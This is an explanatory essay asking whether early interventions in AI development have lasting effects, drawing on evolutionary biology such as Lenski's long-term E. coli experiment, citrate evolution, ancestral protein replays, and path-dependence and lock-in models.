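# Does early intervention in AI development last, or does convergence erase it?

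## What the question means and how an early difference can fade, persist or grow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that can do things people need thought to do, such as writing, programming or planning. Governments, companies and researchers are trying to steer its development early, through laws, safety commitments and choices about how to train the systems. They assume that the changes they make now will still matter later.

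Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the course of technology, and that people who try to steer it can only delay it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues instead that events in the coming decades could shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. He is responding to the "wash out" objection, that the effect of an early action fades until the outcome is what it would have been anyway.

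Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades over the same question about the history of life, and unlike people who study AI policy, they can run some histories more than once.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point and letting it run again to see whether anything like the present living world would result. He doubted that humans would evolve a second time, even in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes, and *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the results.

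The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould's *Wonderful Life* contains two different thought experiments. In one, the tape of life restarts from exactly the same conditions. In the other, some small detail at the outset is different. "Contingency" therefore came to have two meanings. One is that identical starts can lead to different outcomes, and the other is that an outcome depends causally on what came before it. Beatty's own definition, that an outcome is contingent if it depends on a history that did not have to happen, covers both. The philosopher Eric Desjardins adds that both meanings describe the same sort of process, one with several possible paths from a starting point, several possible outcomes, and a probabilistic link between path and outcome.

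Researchers test the two meanings with different experiments. In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions, so any divergence is due to chance. In a historical difference experiment, populations first evolve apart, and researchers then put them all in the same environment to see whether the earlier difference persists.

The distinction matters for anyone hoping to influence AI. If identical starts led to wildly different outcomes through luck alone, many futures would be possible, but that wouldn't mean anyone could choose between them, since the same luck could overwhelm a deliberate push. For an intervention to have a lasting effect, later outcomes must depend on it, so that without it they would have been different, or at least differently likely. Conversely, if ten identical starts all end in the same place, that shows the effects of luck fade,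 but a changed start might still lead to a different outcome.

Convergence occurs when separate histories arrive at similar outcomes. Some biologists reserve the word for lineages that had first diverged a long way, and speak of "parallel" evolution when the ancestors were alike. Blount and colleagues count every independently derived similarity as convergence, because the two cases are so often hard to tell apart. Similarity caused by exchange between lineages is not independent, but it can look like convergence. Bartoszek, Glémin and colleagues (2016), in *The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with migration*, simulated species that exchange genes while each adapts to its own conditions. Strong exchange drew two groups with quite different optima towards the average of those optima, and an analyst who ignored the exchange could mistake the resemblance for very strong convergent evolution. AI companies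 hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and train on much of the same text, so resemblance between their products is weak evidence that each company would have developed similar products alone.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists and political scientists discuss these matters as path dependence, in which the earlier steps of a process change which later outcomes are likely. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, contrasts this with explaining an outcome by current conditions alone. If today's technology and preferences are enough to explain an outcome, its history adds nothing. The economic historian Paul David uses a stricter definition in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, limiting the term to random processes whose long-run distribution of outcomes depends on their own history.

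The difference between the looser usage and David's matters here. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the phrase had become a fashionable way to say that history matters, and distinguishes two kinds. A process is outcome-dependent if the result in one period depends on earlier results (or simply on the date). It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of results depends on earlier results. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but a process can easily be outcome-dependent without being equilibrium-dependent. In early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat at any given time depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. Page's other example is the westward expansion of the United States, where the gold strike near Sutter's Mill affected which regions filled up first,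 but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California without it.

Both of Page's examples are cases of wash-out, in which history affects outcomes in particular years but not in the long run. So if a researcher shows that an early AI policy changed what companies did the year after, the finding establishes outcome dependence but doesn't settle whether the policy's effect lasts.

A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. This definition comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do.

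In everyday use, "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. Forethought prefers the definition by uncertainty because it covers a wider range of cases. Rulers might be able to change their society but never do so. A society might be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. Or a single moment might settle which of two countries dominates the world, while the winner's institutions go on changing for centuries. The definition is somewhat vague, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", and it makes lock-in a large amount of predictable path dependence rather than a separate phenomenon. It also means that an outcome that was certain all along cannot lock in. If AI was always going to automate most work, the day it does so is not a lock-in with respect to automation, however permanent the change.

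### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Biologists use the idea of an adaptive landscape to explain why history has a lasting effect on some processes and not on others. An adaptive landscape is a terrain of possible designs in which height represents how well each design performs. In the original version, the designs are genotypes, those that differ by few mutations lie close together, and height is fitness in a given environment. Natural selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and chance scatter it.

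On a smooth landscape with one peak, selection eventually brings every population to the same summit, wherever it started. A rugged landscape has several peaks, some higher than others. A population that climbs a lower peak gets stuck there because every small step away leads down, so where it ends up depends partly on where it started. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that the metaphor has defects. Real landscapes have far too many dimensions to draw, and a change in the environment can move a peak or turn it into a valley.

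The landscape model also applies to technology if height stands for, say, profit or military strength. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil in effect believe that AI's landscape is smooth. An early push on a smooth landscape changes the route and the date of arrival, but on a rugged one it can also change the destination if it is big enough to carry the process across a valley to the slope of another peak.

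### Three things that can happen to an early difference

**It can fade.** The standard mathematical description of fading is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which biologists use to model how a trait such as body size evolves towards an optimum. In each short interval the trait moves some fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum and also receives a random shock. Averaged over the shocks, its value after time *t* is

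expected value = θ + (x₀ − θ)e^(−αt)

where x₀ is the starting value, θ is the target and α measures the strength of the pull. The term (x₀ − θ) is the early difference, and the exponential shrinks it by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. The half-life of an effect, the time in which half of an early difference disappears, is ln 2/α, or about 0.69 divided by α.

An invented example may help. Suppose that competition would lead AI companies to spend 10% of their research budgets on safety, and that an early campaign gets them up to 18%. With a half-life of two years, the expected figure is 14% after two years, 12% after four and 11% after six. One eighth of the original eight points is left. How much survives in general depends on the half-life and on when one looks:

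| Half-life | Left after 2 years | Left after 6 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 0.02% | practically nothing |
| 2 years | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 50 years | 97% | 92% | 76% |

The random shocks continue, and in the long run they keep the trait fluctuating around θ with a variance of σ²/(2α), where σ is the size of the shocks. Once what remains of an early difference is smaller than these fluctuations, nobody could detect it from a single history.

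The target itself can also move. Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note …"*, stress that biologists mainly use the model to ask whether species in different niches have different optima. The example that introduced the method compared tooth-crown height in horses that graze on grass and horses that browse on leaves. The effect of an action that moves the current value therefore starts to fade at once, while the effect of one that moves the target builds up gradually and lasts as long as the new target does. A company's voluntary promise to spend more than its rivals probably moves the current value. A law that makes unsafe products unprofitable moves the target, at least until it is repealed.

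**It can persist.** If α is zero, there is no pull, the half-life is infinite, and the process is Brownian motion. The expected gap between two histories then stays at its initial size. But the variance of each history grows in proportion to time, so accumulated accidents make the early difference harder to see in any particular case. The difference is more robust on a rugged landscape, where each history is pulled towards its own peak and the distance between the peaks remains.

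In a short record, very slow fading looks just like persistence. Grabowski and colleagues generated 1,200 artificial data sets with no pull in them and ran a conventional statistical test on each. On family trees of only 25 species, the test wrongly detected a pull in 8 to 16% of runs. The researchers think these false alarms do little harm, because the estimated half-lives were mostly longer than the age of the tree, and a pull that weak is effectively no pull. The same reasoning weakens confident claims about AI, because a few years of observations can rule out a half-life of six months but can hardly distinguish a half-life of ten years from a difference that never fades.

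**An early difference can grow** when a lead makes a further lead more likely. The engineer George Stephenson built the first modern railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because that was the width on the coal tramways where he had worked. Most engineers later favoured a broader gauge. But a new line was more useful if it connected with its neighbours, and wagons had to fit the track on both. Each line built to Stephenson's gauge therefore gave later builders more reason to use it, and it is now the gauge of more than half of the world's railway routes.

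Puffert describes a simple model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Two techniques compete for two types of customer, each preferring a different one. Customers value their preferred technique at 10 and the other at 8, and each technique gains one point of value for every ten people who have already adopted it. While the techniques are close, customers follow their own taste and the lead changes at random. Once one technique is more than twenty adoptions ahead, its extra popularity outweighs the two-point difference in taste, so everyone chooses it and its lead keeps growing. If both types of customer are equally common and arrive in random order, each technique starts with an even chance of winning. Giving one technique ten adoptions at the start raises its chance to about 74%, but the same ten adoptions have no effect once the other technique is forty ahead.

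Even here, the early push only changes the odds of each outcome. Page warns against confusing this kind of process with sensitivity to initial conditions in chaos theory, where the starting point fully determines what follows. Courts, for instance, usually follow their early precedents but sometimes overturn them.

### Which feature, and by when

Nothing so far allows a single answer for AI as a whole, because features that share a history can have different half-lives. *Climatic niche conservatism shapes the macroevolution, extinction, and survivorship of crocodile-line archosaurs* gives an example from crocodiles and their extinct relatives. The estimated half-life is 39.9 million years for the average temperature of the places where the animals lived and 8.9 million years for rainfall. After 40 million years, a lineage would on average keep about half of an inherited difference in temperature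 but less than a twentieth of one in rainfall.

Questions about AI include whether a technology appears, when it appears, what form it takes, what values are built into it, and who controls it. The answers can be completely independent. Railways, for example, might have been inevitable by 1850 and their gauge an accident. The two sides in the dispute over AI are also less directly opposed than they sound. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are mostly concerned with which technologies arrive and in what order, and allow that bans can delay them, whereas MacAskill cares most about values, so both sides could be right. But evidence about one of these questions is not evidence about another. The frequency of simultaneous inventions, for instance, doesn't show that it makes no difference who controls the result.

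The time horizon matters as much. A two-year delay to a dangerous technology may matter a great deal to the people who use those years to prepare, and be invisible a century later. A fading effect can still have permanent consequences if it lasts until something locks in. If a difference has a half-life of two years and lock-in is four years away, a quarter of the difference remains when the possibilities narrow, and that may be enough to change which of them survives. The half-life of an effect therefore means little until we compare it with the time left before the next lock-in, if there is one.

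### How developers make an AI model

An early difference can enter at several places inside the AI systems themselves. The best-known systems today, large language models, are neural networks. A neural network is a very long series of simple calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers normally start with random weights.

In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. It receives passages from an enormous collection and assigns probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the process repeats an immense number of times. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not behave consistently, and it will continue a polite letter or a rant equally well.

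Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves. Developers usually train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the terms used above, the scoring rule sets a target and training pulls the model towards it. Whether a value the model picked up earlier survives depends partly on whether acting on it raises the score, lowers it or makes no difference.

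The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. A developer may build the next version on the old weights, in which case earlier traits may carry over directly. If the developer instead starts pretraining from new random weights, traits can pass on only through the training methods and the data, including any text the old model wrote that ends up in it.

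## Twelve populations of bacteria evolved in parallel

On 24 February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, filled twelve flasks with a weak glucose solution and added the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to each. He wanted to study how evolution proceeds over thousands of generations and how much it repeats itself. The bacteria came from one clone, so the twelve populations were genetically identical except for a harmless marker mutation that distinguishes six from the other six. Apart from a few interruptions, researchers have moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day since. The transferred cells multiply a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, before the glucose runs out.

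The bacteria reproduce by dividing, and the flasks stay separate, so differences between the populations can come only from random mutations, the order in which they appear, and which cells survive by chance. Any similarities must have arisen independently.

Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can later revive. To measure how far a population has improved, they mix its cells with cells of the ancestor, let the two compete for the same glucose and count both. They can tell the two apart because the marker mutation makes one type form red colonies and the other white on a special plate. A fitness of 1.1 means that the evolved cells double 1.1 times for each doubling of the ancestor.

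Jeffrey Barrick, who now leads the experiment, gives the latest published count in *LTEE Updates* (Barrick, 2025). The experiment restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after three years in Texas, and the laboratory froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace, it would reach about 85,000 generations in December 2026. That many human generations, at 25 years each, would take about two million years. When a population is contaminated, the laboratory restarts it from a frozen sample, so the populations are not all equally far along. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* lists one as 2,500 generations behind for this reason.

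The twelve flasks are a parallel replay experiment, and the frozen samples also allow a second design, the analytic replay. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, and some of the studies used more than one design.

| Design | What the researchers do | Question | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Start identical populations in identical conditions | Does luck alone make them diverge? | 35 |
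| Historical difference | Let populations diverge, then give them all the same new conditions | Does the earlier difference last? | 14 |
| Analytic replay | Restart one population from several points in its past | When did an outcome become likely? | 5 |

Other researchers have since used the idea of restarting from a saved point on reconstructed proteins and on neural networks.

### What repeated and what didn't

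All twelve populations have evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes across some or all of the populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA.

Each population nevertheless has its own collection of mutations. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, so the number of mutations varies greatly between them. In many populations two or more lineages coexist, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a single lineage to take over in such a simple environment.

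The populations are therefore most alike in overall fitness, less alike in the traits behind it, and least alike in their genes. Blount and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the experiments they surveyed. This makes sense if many different mutations can produce similar performance, because selection acts on performance.

Most of the populations have reached very similar fitness, but small differences persist, which suggests that they are climbing different peaks of the adaptive landscape. Populations that do equally well on glucose can also differ considerably on other foods. It is hard to tell whether the fitness gaps are permanent, because all the populations are still improving. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, Lenski's group found that average fitness through 50,000 generations follows a power law, a curve that rises more and more slowly but has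 no ceiling.

### The maltose experiment

Michael Travisano and colleagues used the differences on other foods to test whether an early difference survives once selection starts to act on it. They took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone, 36 in all. These evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, with the sugar maltose in place of glucose.

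The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at the start. Nothing in the first 2,000 generations had selected for growth on maltose, so these differences were side effects of whichever mutations had helped on glucose. Using three replicates of each clone helped separate the effects of history from those of new chance events. If the old differences had lasted, populations from the same clone would have ended up with similar fitness, far from that of the other populations.

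All the populations rapidly converged. Most of the initial variation in fitness had gone within 1,000 generations, which take about five months of daily transfers. The half-life of the difference was well under 1,000 generations.

Several later experiments gave the same result for fitness, although traces of history often remained in the genes. But the maltose experiment was an easy case for convergence, because the clones had been apart for only 2,000 generations, in identical conditions. A study of 230 yeast strains bred from two very different parents also found that later adaptation erased most of the effect of history, though how much depended slightly on the strain. But two closely related strains of a virus had distinctly different capacities for further adaptation, and *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to glucose at different speeds, which their initial fitness did not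 fully explain. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to close the gap between populations that have been apart for longer and in more different environments.

### One population began to use citrate

The flasks have always contained a second possible food, citrate. It helps *E. coli* take up iron, and about 10 micromoles per litre is enough for that, but the medium contains 1,700, compared with only 139 of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018) traces the excess to a 1950 recipe, whose inventors wanted citrate because it made penicillin better at killing bacteria in a particular laboratory procedure. Later laboratories adopted the medium for other purposes and left the amount unchanged, which is itself a small example of path dependence.

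*E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. The bacterium has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present.

In January 2003, after about 31,000 generations, a lineage in one flask began to use the citrate. A mutation had duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a copy of the transporter gene behind a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The first citrate users could consume only a small fraction of the supply before the next transfer. Further mutations, including one that activated a second transporter, let their descendants use all of it. By about 33,000 generations those descendants dominated the flask, and the population had grown several-fold. A lineage that could not use citrate survived beside them for about 10,000 generations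 before dying out. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after 70,000 generations.

### The replays from frozen samples

Two explanations were plausible for why such a useful trait appeared only once and so late. It might have required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, in which case this population was lucky. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated.

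Zachary Blount, then a doctoral student of Lenski's, saw that a replay could distinguish the two explanations. If the mutation was merely rare, cells from any point in the population's past should be equally likely to produce citrate users, but if it depended on earlier mutations, only cells from after those mutations should have a good chance.

Blount restarted the population with clones from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. By a standard statistical rule, finding none in 8.4 trillion cells means that the ancestor's true rate of producing citrate users is probably below one in 2.8 trillion. The trait evolved again only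 from clones of generation 20,000 or later, and significantly more often from the later clones.

Successes were very rare even then, and some replays ran for months. The replays therefore show that the odds changed, but not exactly which generation or mutation changed them.

Blount calls the earlier mutations *potentiating*, because they make a trait possible without producing it. In his account, a new trait evolves in three stages: potentiating mutations accumulate, a further mutation produces a weak version of the trait, and selection refines it. The first stage relies on epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are already present. Selection cannot favour a potentiating mutation for the sake of a trait that doesn't exist yet, so the mutation has to spread by luck or because it is useful for something else.

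One such mutation affected how the cells handle acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose that they can also eat. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, it helped the cells grow on acetate and later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. There was probably more than one potentiating step. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three long-lived lineages, and clones from all three could produce citrate users in the replays. Clones from the lineage that had produced them in the original flask succeeded significantly more often, which suggests they had an additional advantage.

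### Useful, then harmful, then useful again

Leon and colleagues inserted a copy of the activated transporter gene into the ancestor and into 23 strains from later in the population's history, instead of waiting for the mutation to appear. They then measured whether the gene helped or harmed each strain.

The new gene raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference such a test can detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%, apparently because the cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer. The natural mutation raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where the trait finally evolved.

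So a weak ability to use citrate would probably have been slightly useful on the first day, but it faced competition from mutations that improved growth on glucose. In a month of transfers, the ancestor doubles about 200 times. A mutant that is 1% fitter doubles two extra times, which quadruples its numbers relative to the ancestor, while one that is 10% fitter doubles twenty extra times and increases about a million-fold. The citrate user would have died out long before further mutations could make it good at using citrate.

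Some of the winning glucose mutations then made the first step towards citrate use harmful. Other mutations later restored its small benefit, and by then fewer large improvements on glucose remained, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. Leon and colleagues also tested whether the other lineages in the flask had helped, by adding citrate users to a sample of the whole population from generation 31,000. They found no sign of help, as the citrate users' advantage was about 0.9%, no greater than in an ordinary test.

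These results complicate the idea of a steady build-up towards the trait. Blount had inferred from the replays that earlier mutations raised the rate at which citrate users appeared. Leon and colleagues measured how citrate users would have fared once they appeared, and found no strain in which the mutation was significantly more beneficial than in the ancestor. The two findings are compatible, since a trait can seldom arise and also seldom survive when it does. But when citrate use evolved depended on the state of the competition as well as on the population's own genes.

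### Does direct selection make the history irrelevant?

In 2016 Van Hofwegen and colleagues objected that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use much faster than Lenski's experiment implies, because they had obtained citrate-using mutants far sooner by selecting directly for growth on citrate. They also disputed that the change involved any "generation of new genetic information", a phrase Taylor quotes in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*. Taylor considers the ensuing argument more about semantics than science.

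Blount and colleagues reply in their review that obtaining these mutants took prolonged, intense and focused selection. Lenski's flasks received glucose every day, so a cell slightly better at eating citrate still had to compete with cells much better at eating glucose.

The objection limits what the citrate result shows. *E. coli* can evolve the trait, and the long wait was specific to one environment. If conditions reward a particular outcome strongly enough, populations may reach it from many starting points. History had a large effect in this experiment because the first step gave an advantage of about 1 or 2% and other mutations offered more. Anyone arguing that an AI technology is inevitable because it would be profitable therefore needs to consider whether the early, crude versions would also have been profitable, and what else was competing for the same money.

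### Hungry bacteria and two kinds of yeast

An outcome can depend on earlier mutations and still be repeatable. In *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024) followed five *E. coli* populations that received no new food after July 2015 and survived by recycling dead cells. They sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Among clones without raised mutation rates, about 88% of the mutations fell in places that had mutated in at least two populations, although those places make up less than 6% of the genome.

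Yet a third of the repeatedly mutated places were statistically linked to mutations elsewhere. In most linked pairs, one mutation consistently came before the other, as expected if the later mutation was useful only after the earlier one. These are associations from five flasks, so some may have other causes. If they are real, each step depends on the last, but the populations still tend to take the same steps because the early ones recur so reliably.

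Comparing different species is a harder test. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fission yeast with budding yeast, the species used in baking and brewing. The two share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but they separated so long ago that the genes no longer lie in the same order. The team started 15 populations of fission yeast, lost five to contamination and pipetting errors, and kept ten going for 10,000 generations under conditions that matched an earlier experiment with budding yeast.

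The same genes mutated repeatedly within each species, but these genes differed between the two species. In budding yeast, the repeated mutations clustered in genes for mating, making a component of DNA, and regulating growth. In fission yeast, most involved the response to low oxygen or to chemical damage. Fission yeast relies more on oxygen, which was scarce because the plates had lids and were not shaken. Its most common adaptation was a change in metabolism that reduced its need for oxygen. The budding yeast populations had not shown this change, but some wild fission yeasts had already undergone it.

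All the evolved fission yeast populations were fitter than their ancestor, but budding yeast had started out much fitter in these conditions and also gained more. Even after ten times as many generations, the two species showed no sign of the rapid convergence that Travisano and colleagues had seen on maltose. History is one possible explanation. Another is that the same plate may be a different environment for a species that depends on oxygen than for one that ferments well without it, so N'Guessan and colleagues say only that contingency may contribute to the difference.

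### A lead that vanished and a difference nobody could see

Another replay from Lenski's flasks directly compares the two kinds of early difference. Robert Woods and colleagues revived four closely related clones from very early in a different population. Some belonged to the lineage that eventually took over the flask, and others to a lineage that died out. When they were sampled, the clones from the lineage that took over were measurably less fit, so anyone judging by fitness at that point would have picked the wrong lineage.

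The researchers replayed evolution from these clones to find out why the weaker lineage had won. Its cells were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. Sequencing and genetic engineering traced this to epistasis between mutations at two places in the genome. The losers' lead was in current performance, like the differences on maltose, and selection overcame it. The winners prevailed because their earlier mutations affected which later ones would be useful, as the potentiating mutations for citrate use did.

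People who want to influence AI for a long time might therefore do better to change which later steps developers can take or benefit from than to give one company or method a temporary lead in performance. But it is hard to know in advance which changes will have that effect. Blount and Woods could find the decisive mutations because they already knew which lineages had succeeded and had the frozen ancestors to test. At generation 20,000, nobody had reason to expect that one of the populations would be living on citrate 13,000 generations later.

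## Ancient proteins evolved again in the laboratory

Biologists can estimate what some proteins in the earliest animals were like and recreate them. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acids, and their order determines how the chain folds and what it can do. Researchers can infer a protein's most probable sequence in a common ancestor by comparing its versions in many living species. They then synthesise a gene for that sequence and put the gene into living cells.

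In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) used such proteins to restart evolution from points hundreds of millions of years apart. The clones in the maltose experiment had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations.

### Four runs from each of six proteins

If a researcher evolves two different ancestors once each and gets different results, the ancestors may have had different options, or either might have given a different result on a second try. Repeating the run from one ancestor would measure chance but not the effect of the starting point. Separating the two requires several runs from each of several ancestors. The spread among runs from one ancestor measures chance, and any additional difference between runs from different ancestors is due to history. Xie and colleagues call only this additional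 part "contingency", which is narrower than Beatty's definition.

The team chose the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control when an animal's cells kill themselves. Two of its branches differ in which other proteins they bind. Human MCL-1 binds BID and NOXA, while human BCL-2 binds BID but not NOXA. The reconstruction indicates that their common ancestor, which predates the last common ancestor of all animals, bound both, and that the BCL-2 branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA. To check this, the team also built versions of key ancestors with every plausible alternative amino acid swapped in, an average of 24 per protein. All but two had binding similar to that of the main versions.

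The researchers started with six proteins. Three bound both BID and NOXA, and the researchers selected them to lose NOXA binding. The other three bound only BID, and the researchers selected them to gain NOXA binding. Each group contained one modern human protein and two reconstructed ancestors.

The team put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria. They engineered the bacteria so that the virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound the required partner. In the runs that selected against binding NOXA, a protein that bound it caused the bacteria to make a defective viral component, which left most of the offspring non-infectious. The bacteria also raised the mutation rate. Each of the 24 runs lasted four days, enough for about 100 rounds of viral replication.

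Every run produced proteins with the required binding, but the mutations responsible rarely matched between runs. Across all the runs, 100 new amino-acid states (a particular amino acid at a particular position) reached a frequency above 5%. Of these, 73 appeared in only one run each, and only four arose in more than one replicate from multiple starting points. The one mutation shared by every run with the same target shortened the protein and had no detectable effect on binding.

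On average, two runs from the same protein differed in 78% of the states they had acquired, and two runs from different proteins with the same target differed in 92%. Xie and colleagues also measured genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn copies differ at a variable site. Chance increased this variance by about 30% on average, and different starting proteins increased it by a further 80%.

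The effect of contingency grew as the starting proteins became more distantly related, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. For proteins as far apart as today's human MCL-1 and BCL-2, contingency roughly doubled the variance, an effect three times as large as that of chance. Of the 40 states acquired in runs from the two most distantly related proteins selected to gain NOXA binding, only one appeared in runs from both.

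Evolution was probably more repeatable in the laboratory than it is in nature, because the populations were huge, selection was strong and mutations were frequent. But a protein in an animal cell also interacts with many other molecules, which may rule out some of the solutions that worked in the experiment.

### Why the order of mutations matters

History had this effect because of epistasis, as in the citrate replays. In an invented example, a protein has to stay folded to function and has one unit of stability to spare. Mutation A adds two units and does nothing else. Mutation B lets the protein bind a new partner but costs two units.

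| Mutations present | Stability to spare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | Works, old partner only |
| A | 3 | Works, old partner only |
| B | −1 | Unfolds |
| A and B | 1 | Works, binds the new partner |

If B comes first, the protein unfolds and selection removes the mutation. If A comes first, B is useful when it arrives. Once both are present, losing A would unfold the protein, so A is no longer optional. This is a simple case of entrenchment, in which a feature becomes harder to change as more is built on it. A related protein that never acquired A cannot benefit from B, even under identical selection.

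Influenza has evolved in much this way. In *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*, Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013) recreated every intermediate along a path of 39 mutations that one of the virus's proteins had taken. Several of the mutations made the protein less stable and were harmful when the researchers put them into the original protein alone. They had spread in the virus without doing harm because stabilising mutations had come before or with them.

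Something similar happened within the four days of the BCL-2 experiment. All four runs that started from human MCL-1 acquired the same mutation, which did much to stop the protein binding NOXA, but only in combination with other mutations. Those other mutations differed from run to run, because several sets would work and which one arose was a matter of chance.

Xie and colleagues also transferred sets of mutations that had worked in one starting protein into others that had undergone the same selection. Eleven of the twelve transfers failed. The one that succeeded was between the two most similar proteins, and the transfer in the opposite direction failed.

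Interactions between mutations, called epistasis, can also make new functions easier to reach. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* draws this conclusion from a reanalysis of measurements of an ancient protein that binds DNA.

### How long a mutation's effect stays the same

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, followed these changes over 700 million years. They studied the part of steroid hormone receptors that binds DNA, which is 76 amino acids long. They measured the effect of each of the 1,444 possible single amino acid changes in seven reconstructed ancestors and two modern proteins.

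About 60% of the mutations had significantly different effects in different proteins, and 22% raised activity in some and lowered it in others. Of the mutations whose effects changed, 92% best fit Brownian motion, the process described earlier that has no pull. The effects drifted gradually, in no particular direction, as many small interactions accumulated.

Park and colleagues define a mutation's "memory half-life" as the amount of sequence change after which the correlation between its old and new effects has halved. This measures how long a mutation's old effect helps predict its new one, not how long an early difference lasts. For the roughly one quarter of mutations with short half-lives, the effect in the ancestor of all steroid receptors accounted for only 10% of the variation in effects in a modern human receptor, which differs from that ancestor at 42% of positions. For the 54%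 of mutations with long half-lives, it accounted for 98%.

Most of the mutations whose effects never changed destroyed the protein in all nine versions. Only 5% of all mutations had an effect that was both stable and non-destructive. Over long periods, it was much easier to predict what would break the protein than what would improve it. The mutations the protein could tolerate also changed over time. Of the short-memory mutations that the early receptor could have tolerated, 90% later became unacceptable in at least one descendant.

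*Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis* (Birgy, Roussel and colleagues, 2026), a study of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme, at first seems to conflict with this. The researchers made more than 14,000 variants of the enzyme, TEM-1, each with one or two changes in a stretch of eleven amino acids. A third of the single changes were fatal in every combination. Of the rest, about 90% had effects that depended on what else had changed. Yet a simple model where each mutation adds or subtracts a fixed amount of stability, as in the invented example, predicted most of these interactions. Sequences of distantly related enzymes also partly predicted whether two mutations would help or hinder each other. The researchers conclude that the causes of epistasis are long-lasting, and reject the idea that interactions are fully volatile.

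The two findings are compatible. Park and colleagues corrected for each protein's overall level of activity before comparing mutations, so they measured more specific interactions. Birgy and colleagues mostly found a general effect of stability, in a part of the enzyme away from its active site. A protein can need to stay folded for as long as it exists, even though the effect of a particular mutation depends on what else has changed the protein's stability.

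The effect of a protein's history on its later evolution may also depend on whether its function changes. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, simulated proteins that only had to keep their existing function and found little entrenchment. They suspect that strong entrenchment in nature results mostly from adaptation.

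Even a long-lasting influence may eventually fade. Rossi, Di Bari and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuations and the limit of predictability in protein evolution*, simulated many runs from each of many ancestors and tracked how far the sequences had moved. At first, most of the variation came from differences between the ancestors. Later, chance events within each run dominated and the ancestor's influence disappeared, though it lasted longer for ancestors with more epistatic constraints. This is compatible with the BCL-2 result, in which contingency grew with the distance between starting points rather than with the time since the start.

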